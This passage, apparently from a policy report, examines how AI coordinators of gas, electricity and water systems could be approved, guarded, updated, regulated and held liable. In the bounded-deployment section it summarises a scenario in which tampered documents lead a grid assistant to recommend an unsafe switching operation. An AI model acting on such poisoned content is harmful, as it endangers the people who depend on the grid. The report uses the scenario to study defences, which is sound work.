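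In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also considers early international agreement on using gatekeepers less likely than before. The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on tools that help AI systems write and check proofs. Energy dispatch and water treatment remain possible applications. ARIA's change of direction postpones the test that matters most for infrastructure, but it is not evidence that gatekeepers fail.

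Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Dalrymple's original plan was partly a response to sceptics who doubted that anyone could specify safety in the real world, that systems meeting such a specification could compete commercially, or that companies would use them. Software provides encouraging evidence from HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. However, a program's behaviour is much easier to specify than a frozen gas field's, and AI that finds proofs faster won't correct a wrong assumption about the field. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

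### Bounded deployment

Companies can also limit the damage a mistake could do. Thapa and colleagues define bounded deployment as deliberately restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of its actions can spread. The company gives the system only the permissions it needs, isolates it from other systems, requires human approval for some actions and keeps a way to undo what it does.

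*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under specific constraints. For example, if the coordinator may switch off no more than 50 MW every five minutes, and its supervisors need 30 minutes to notice and stop a mistake, it could wrongly disconnect about 300 MW. The electricity company doesn't need to know how the model works to show that its grid would survive this.

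The calculation assumes that the supervisors do notice. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker tampers with documents that a grid assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching operation that appears to follow procedure, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms approves it. Other tools reuse the false information, which makes the mistake harder to contain. Human approval is therefore weakest in an emergency, when the coordinator would be most active.

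Small limits can also add up. If ten electricity companies each allow a copy of the same model to disconnect 300 MW before anyone intervenes, a shared error could disconnect 3,000 MW. The limit would have to apply to all the companies together, so someone would have to add up what each has allowed.

The most serious problem is that an action can be reversible in one sector and irreversible in another. An operator can restore power to a circuit in minutes, but if that circuit feeds a gas well, the well may freeze during the outage and stay shut for days. Similarly, when a local gas network loses pressure, technicians usually have to visit each home before they can safely restore the supply. An electrical engineer who didn't know about gas systems might reasonably classify switching off a circuit as easy to undo.

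### The expertise problem returns in the guard

All of these approaches eventually need cross-sector knowledge. Suppose the grid is 1,000 MW short and the coordinator proposes to disconnect 1,000 MW of customers. A guard that understands only electricity would approve, because supply would match demand. But if some of the circuits feed gas sites, and the lost gas costs the grid 200 MW of generation, it is still 200 MW short. Disconnecting another 200 MW in the same way costs 40 MW more, and so on. If every cut costs the grid a fraction f of its size in lost generation, then

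total cut needed = shortfall / (1 − f)

With f = 0.2, the operators have to disconnect 1,250 MW. A guard can't judge the plan without knowing f, which depends on the circuits, the wells, the backup generators and the weather. The companies wanted the coordinator because it could supply this knowledge. If an AI model also supplies f to the guard, the guard and the coordinator may share an error. If engineers can work out f by themselves, they already have much of the expertise that seemed to require a general AI system.

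Checking an action can be much easier than choosing it. Suppose the coordinator must switch off ten of 40 circuits. There are about 848 million ways to do so, and finding the least harmful one may take a long search. To check that a proposal spares the gas sites, the guard only has to look up ten circuits in a list. It doesn't need to know how a gas well works or why the coordinator chose those circuits.

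A guard can check the coordinator's plans when safety is a fixed limit that a plan either meets or doesn't. In a mild cold spell, for example, the companies could require that no gas site or hospital loses power. This approach stops working if the guard has to confirm that a plan is the best available, because it must then compare the alternatives, which is the coordinator's job. That could happen in a severe freeze, when every possible plan may break some such rule and the guard has to pick the least bad one.

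The reply also depends on the list being complete. If nobody has recorded that a circuit feeds a well, the guard will approve switching off that circuit, however simple the check is. Physically inspecting the sites would therefore improve safety more than building a more sophisticated guard.

Engineers can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by assuming the worst. If they know only that f lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the guard can require a cut large enough for 0.3, about 1,430 MW. But if f is really 0.1, a cut of about 1,110 MW would have been enough, so customers using around 320 MW would lose their heating unnecessarily. A pessimistic guard is a good choice when too much caution does little harm, as when deciding how much gas to store in the autumn, but during a freeze it can itself cause deaths.

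Bloomfield and Rushby explain that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and add safeguards only if they can't. Here that would mean putting reliable backup generators at the gas sites, which would bring f close to zero. An electricity guard would then need very little knowledge of gas, apart from whether those generators work and have fuel. The generators would also remove part of the reason for a cross-sector coordinator, although the companies would still have to share scarce gas between homes and power stations.

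### Approval after an update

An approval covers one version of the system in one setting, and both will change. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers have traditionally examined a system more closely before its first use than when it is updated. This approach suits general AI models poorly because developers revise them often and customers can adapt them. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to release a model. They want developers to maintain the case from the start of design until the system is retired.

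Dividing the safety case into modules shows which claims a change affects. When the model is updated, engineers have to recheck the claims about truthful reporting and units of time, but the pressure limiter's test records remain valid. If the vendor changes only the documents that the model searches, engineers have to review the module for the adapted version. They also have to check that a gatekeeper's proof applies to the current controller, because a proof about an earlier version is worthless. When a proof passes between organisations, the recipient needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in use, and Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem.

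A guard may provide less protection after an update to the AI system, even if the guard itself hasn't changed. If the new version attempts ten catastrophic actions a year instead of one, a guard that misses one in 1,000 will let one through about once a century instead of once in 1,000 years. The company therefore needs to measure how often the new version attempts dangerous actions, as well as confirming that the guard still works.

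The company can do this before giving the new version any authority. It could replay past cold spells and have the old and new versions make proposals without carrying any out. It could then use the new version as an adviser for some months before giving it the old version's permissions. Finishing this by autumn would avoid introducing an untested model in midwinter, but an urgent security fix might not be able to wait. In that case, the company could reduce the coordinator's authority until the tests were complete.

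Once the new version is running, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for small violations that may warn of larger ones. One example is how often a driverless car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. The gas company could count the nights on which its stored gas fell below a planned reserve, even if nobody lost supply. A sudden increase would be a reason to reopen the safety case before anything went wrong.

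Some of the most important changes happen outside the AI system. If the gas company replaces a gas-driven compressor with an electric one, the model, its guards and the electricity network all stay the same, but the link between the sectors becomes stronger and the old value of f is wrong. The electricity company would have no reason to review its safety case unless somebody told it about the new compressor.

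## Who could approve a system that spans sectors

A gas company that installs an electric compressor may have to tell its own regulator, but usually not the electricity company's. Regulators divide their work by sector, much as engineers do. An AI system that spanned several sectors would therefore need several approvals, each covering only part of what it could do.

Suppose a vendor offers the same AI system to four American customers: a nuclear plant, an electricity control room, a water utility and an air traffic control centre. Each wants the system to give advice at first and to operate equipment later.

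### Four customers and four kinds of approval

| Customer | Who would decide | Main rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | The company for minor changes, the NRC for others | Federal rules on changes to a licensed plant | A written evaluation of the effect on accidents, or a full safety analysis |
| Electricity control room | The company, with NERC and FERC enforcing standards | Mandatory reliability standards | Records that show compliance, such as security tests and regular checks of the grid |
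| Water utility | The state's drinking water agency, if treatment changes | Safe Drinking Water Act and state law | Engineering plans and water samples |
| Air traffic control centre | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs the centre | The FAA's own safety management rules | An analysis of hazards, and trials |

The nuclear plant would face the strictest outside review. Its owner may make a change without NRC approval if a written evaluation shows, among other things, that the change would not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally or create a new type of accident. A program that sorted maintenance records would easily pass. One that controlled safety equipment would probably need an amendment to the plant's licence, and the owner would have to show that a software fault couldn't disable several safeguards at once. Replacing the operators would be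 even harder, because only licensed people may manipulate a reactor's controls. Some of these rules may change, since a 2025 executive order requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI focuses mainly on preparing its staff to review AI systems. In 2024 the NRC joined the British and Canadian nuclear regulators in recommending that companies consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies less on detailed rules than the NRC does and more on each company's safety case, so a British operator would have more freedom to propose something new but would have to make more of the safety argument itself.

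The electricity company could install the system without anyone's permission. NERC writes the reliability standards and FERC approves them, but neither licenses control room software. Whatever tools the company uses, the standards require certified operators in the control room and an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. The standards cover the main transmission grid, while state commissions oversee local networks, including the circuits that Texas companies switched off in 2021. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on AI in 2025, but it describes good practice and adds no new approval process.

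Water regulators focus mostly on water quality. The federal Environmental Protection Agency limits contaminants, and nearly every state enforces those limits, reviews changes to treatment and certifies operators. In March 2023 the agency told states to check utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states sued, with support from water industry associations, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. It would probably also struggle to make inspectors assess an AI model.

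The FAA runs US air traffic control and, through a separate office, oversees its safety. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which deals mainly with aircraft, recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. The European Union separates the two roles more clearly. Its aviation safety agency, EASA, certifies the equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI.

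All four American sectors require qualified people in important operating jobs. These rules can allow an AI adviser because a qualified person still makes the decision, so the vendor could sell to all four customers without any regulator reviewing the model as a whole. The legal questions are harder when the customers want to give the model operating authority.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across most sectors. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy.

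These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, as are later copies of the same design. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell a first copy early, although frequent updates might soon end the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

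Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system meant only for automation or for optimising performance does not meet the first condition, according to the regulation's preamble. It might still meet the second if a mistake could hurt someone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the definition changed. The accompanying examples of high-risk systems include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights. The Commission excludes programs that forecast electricity demand or warn a control room of a coming outage, because operators have other safeguards and decide what to do. AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the critical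 infrastructure rules, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

In one of its examples, the Commission classes a program that forecasts imbalances on the grid as not high-risk. It accepts that bad forecasts could mislead companies, affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it sees no direct link between the program and the harm. That reasoning suits a cross-sector system badly, because harm that crosses from one sector to another is usually indirect. In Texas, planners assumed that gas-fired power stations would have enough fuel, and an AI forecast with the same error could have contributed to the blackout without controlling any equipment. The case for classing a coordinator as high-risk would be stronger if it chose which circuits to switch off, since it could cut off a hospital.

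A high-risk classification wouldn't bring in an outside examiner either, because suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. The EU's new list of specialities for outside assessors includes agentic AI as a technology, but biometric systems are the only stand-alone high-risk use on it. Self-assessment is quicker and uses the supplier's knowledge of its model, but the supplier may know little about the customer's pumps and nothing about a neighbouring gas company.

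Supervision is divided too. The Commission, through its AI Office, alone supervises general-purpose models. The office also supervises many systems built by the developer of the underlying model, but the July regulation leaves critical infrastructure systems to national authorities because those authorities have expertise in the sectors. Aviation authorities still oversee their own sector, but must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new rules. In the EU, the imagined vendor might answer to the AI Office for its model, to national authorities for the water and electricity systems, to EASA for air traffic control and to a national nuclear regulator for the plant.

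### American guidance on operational technology

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in infrastructure. The closest thing to a cross-sector rulebook is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued this guidance with the FBI and seven other government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The risks it describes include AI that bypasses a safety process and models that gradually stop matching the equipment.

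Unlike a sector rule, the guidance applies to both pumps and power stations. But it is voluntary, and CISA doesn't license infrastructure. Even its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition asked for such a directive in October after attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been connected to the internet. The directive would cover the agencies' own buildings and equipment, so a city's water utility would not have to follow it.

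CISA is also looking to hire generalists rather than sector specialists. Its acting chief wants "people that can pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists may be better at noticing when two sectors have the same weakness, but they may be less likely to know that a particular gas well needs electricity. The choice between general and specialised AI involves a similar trade-off.

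### Risks outside every regulator's remit

In an example from McDermid and colleagues, maritime agencies in Britain and the United States would be responsible for judging an AI system that plans ships' voyages. The same model might also plan train journeys or deliveries of fuel to power stations, but the agencies have neither the legal power nor the capacity to assess the risks of those uses.

The two obstacles need different remedies. A regulator needs legal power to demand records from a company outside its sector, however many experts it employs, and without capacity it might not understand the records it receives. Texas tried to remedy both problems after 2021 with its mapping committee.

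McDermid and colleagues propose a division of labour between sector regulators and the national AI regulators that countries are setting up.

1. Sector regulators keep responsibility for AI systems built for a purpose in their own sector.
2. The national AI regulator studies general models and tells sector regulators what it learns about how they fail.
3. It also examines risks that could affect many sectors together.
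4. A sector regulator that finds a problem of wider concern reports it to the national AI regulator, which can warn the others.

The third task uses the idea of a "particular risk", which comes from aviation. If an aircraft's engine breaks apart, the fragments may cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines, so engineers can't assess each system separately. The comparable question for AI is what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Britain in August 2023, when one unusual flight plan stopped the main computer that processes flight plans. The backup ran the same software and stopped seconds later. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

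The proposal builds on expertise that sector regulators already have and would need only modest changes to the law. It would work well for an error like the one about pumps restarting, because if the water regulator found it, the electricity regulator would soon know. The EU already has part of the arrangement. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which a maritime or water regulator would have had little chance of doing effectively alone.

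However, sharing information doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. If electricity companies in ten states each limited how much the same model could disconnect, an AI regulator could warn that the limits added up to a dangerous total, but each state's commission might reasonably answer that its own company's limit was safe. The AI regulator would need the power to set a combined limit, or at least to suspend the model's operating authority until the states agreed on one. It would also need engineers who understood the links between sectors, because someone who knows only how models fail won't know which compressors lack backup power.

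### A single regulator or shared evidence

A single infrastructure-AI regulator would have that power from the start. It could see every customer's safety case, require gas and electricity companies to hand over compatible records, and refuse a system whose uses were each safe alone but unsafe together. The vendor would apply to one regulator. New York's Public Service Commission, which is auditing AI in electricity, gas and water companies together, shows that one body can cover several kinds of utility.

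The new regulator would be difficult to staff, because it would need nuclear engineers, air traffic specialists and water chemists, or would have to borrow them from the existing regulators. Britain moved its nuclear inspectors out of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates many industries, and into a separate body that became fully independent in 2014, partly to make it easier to recruit and keep specialists. A single regulator could also blur responsibility. If it approved an AI system that the NRC considered unsafe, someone would have to decide which regulator prevailed. And if it misunderstood a model, the mistake would affect every sector.

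Mutual recognition is a less drastic option. One regulator would accept evidence that another had already examined, as American and European aviation authorities do for much of each other's work on aircraft. This would suit the part of a modular safety case that covers the general model. For example, the nuclear regulator could test whether a model reports its own actions truthfully, and the water regulator could use the result without repeating the tests. Small regulators would gain the most, since few could afford to examine a large model themselves.

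Shared evidence has the same weakness as shared models. Suppose each of four regulators has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain flaw. If they examine the model independently, all four miss it once in 625 cases (0.2⁴). If three rely on the fourth, all four miss it once in five. Real regulators would use similar tests, so the true difference would be smaller. Aviation regulators faced this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, and after the two crashes EASA insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

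The weight of evidence also depends on the setting it comes from. A model's record advising a water utility is weak support for letting it disconnect power circuits during a freeze. Mutual recognition would work best if regulators shared the raw results and conditions of each test, and each kept the right to reject the others' results. It would not address the links between sectors, because no regulator would have examined them.

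The proposal from McDermid and colleagues looks like the best starting point of the three, provided that someone also gets authority over the links between sectors. A joint committee of the affected regulators could hold that authority without a new agency being created. It would have the power to demand records and impose combined limits, while the nuclear regulator would remain responsible for the reactor. The committee would be slower than a single regulator and might deadlock, so it would need a rule for disagreements, such as limiting the AI system to giving advice until all the members agree.

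### Who would pay for a failure

Approval from a regulator usually doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Suppose the coordinator switches off a circuit during a freeze, a gas compressor stops, and people are hurt when their heating fails. In this case, the model had misread a record, the electricity company had skipped a test of its guard, and the gas company had never reported that its compressor needed power. Thapa and colleagues include unclear responsibility between vendor and operator in their scenario of an AI mistake on a grid, and a third company makes responsibility harder to assign.

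In the United States, the answer would depend mostly on state law and the contracts. Suppose a Texas jury put the harm at $100 million and assigned 30 percent of the responsibility to the vendor, 45 percent to the electricity company and 25 percent to the gas company. Each would normally pay only its own share, because Texas makes a defendant liable for the whole amount only if it is more than 50 percent responsible. If the gas company went bankrupt, the victims could lose $25 million.

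Claims over failures that spread between sectors might not reach a jury. Courts have often protected utilities from claims after blackouts, partly for fear of ruinous damages. A tenant who fell on unlit stairs in his building during New York's 1977 blackout sued Consolidated Edison. The state's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed him no duty, because its contract for lighting the shared areas was with the landlord. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits over the 2021 freeze, and a lower court ruled that generating companies owed no duty to retail customers. Customers in a neighbouring sector would have an even more distant relationship with the company that caused their loss.

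The vendor's liability is less settled. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, which matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. Contracts between businesses also commonly cap what a vendor owes. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, and in 2025 a Georgia judge declined to dismiss claims including gross negligence. Delta was CrowdStrike's customer, but a business that lost money because its water supplier used a faulty AI system would not be the vendor's customer, and would usually find it hard to recover a purely financial loss from the vendor.

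A 2024 EU directive will give victims a clearer route to compensation by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person who proves that a defect caused the harm can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even if an operator's mistake contributed. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of it from others who were responsible. Courts can presume a defect where the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. But the directive protects individuals, so it wouldn't help a water company recover its own losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves claims based on carelessness largely to national law.

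Nuclear accidents are the main exception. British law makes the plant's operator liable for nuclear damage even if a supplier caused the accident, and American law reaches a similar result by having the industry's insurance cover suppliers too. Victims don't have to work out which company was at fault before they are paid. A government could extend this idea to cross-sector AI by making one company compensate victims and letting it recover the money from the others afterwards. The companies would then have a reason to agree in advance who inspects the compressors, though a vendor that paid none of the compensation would have less reason to correct its model.
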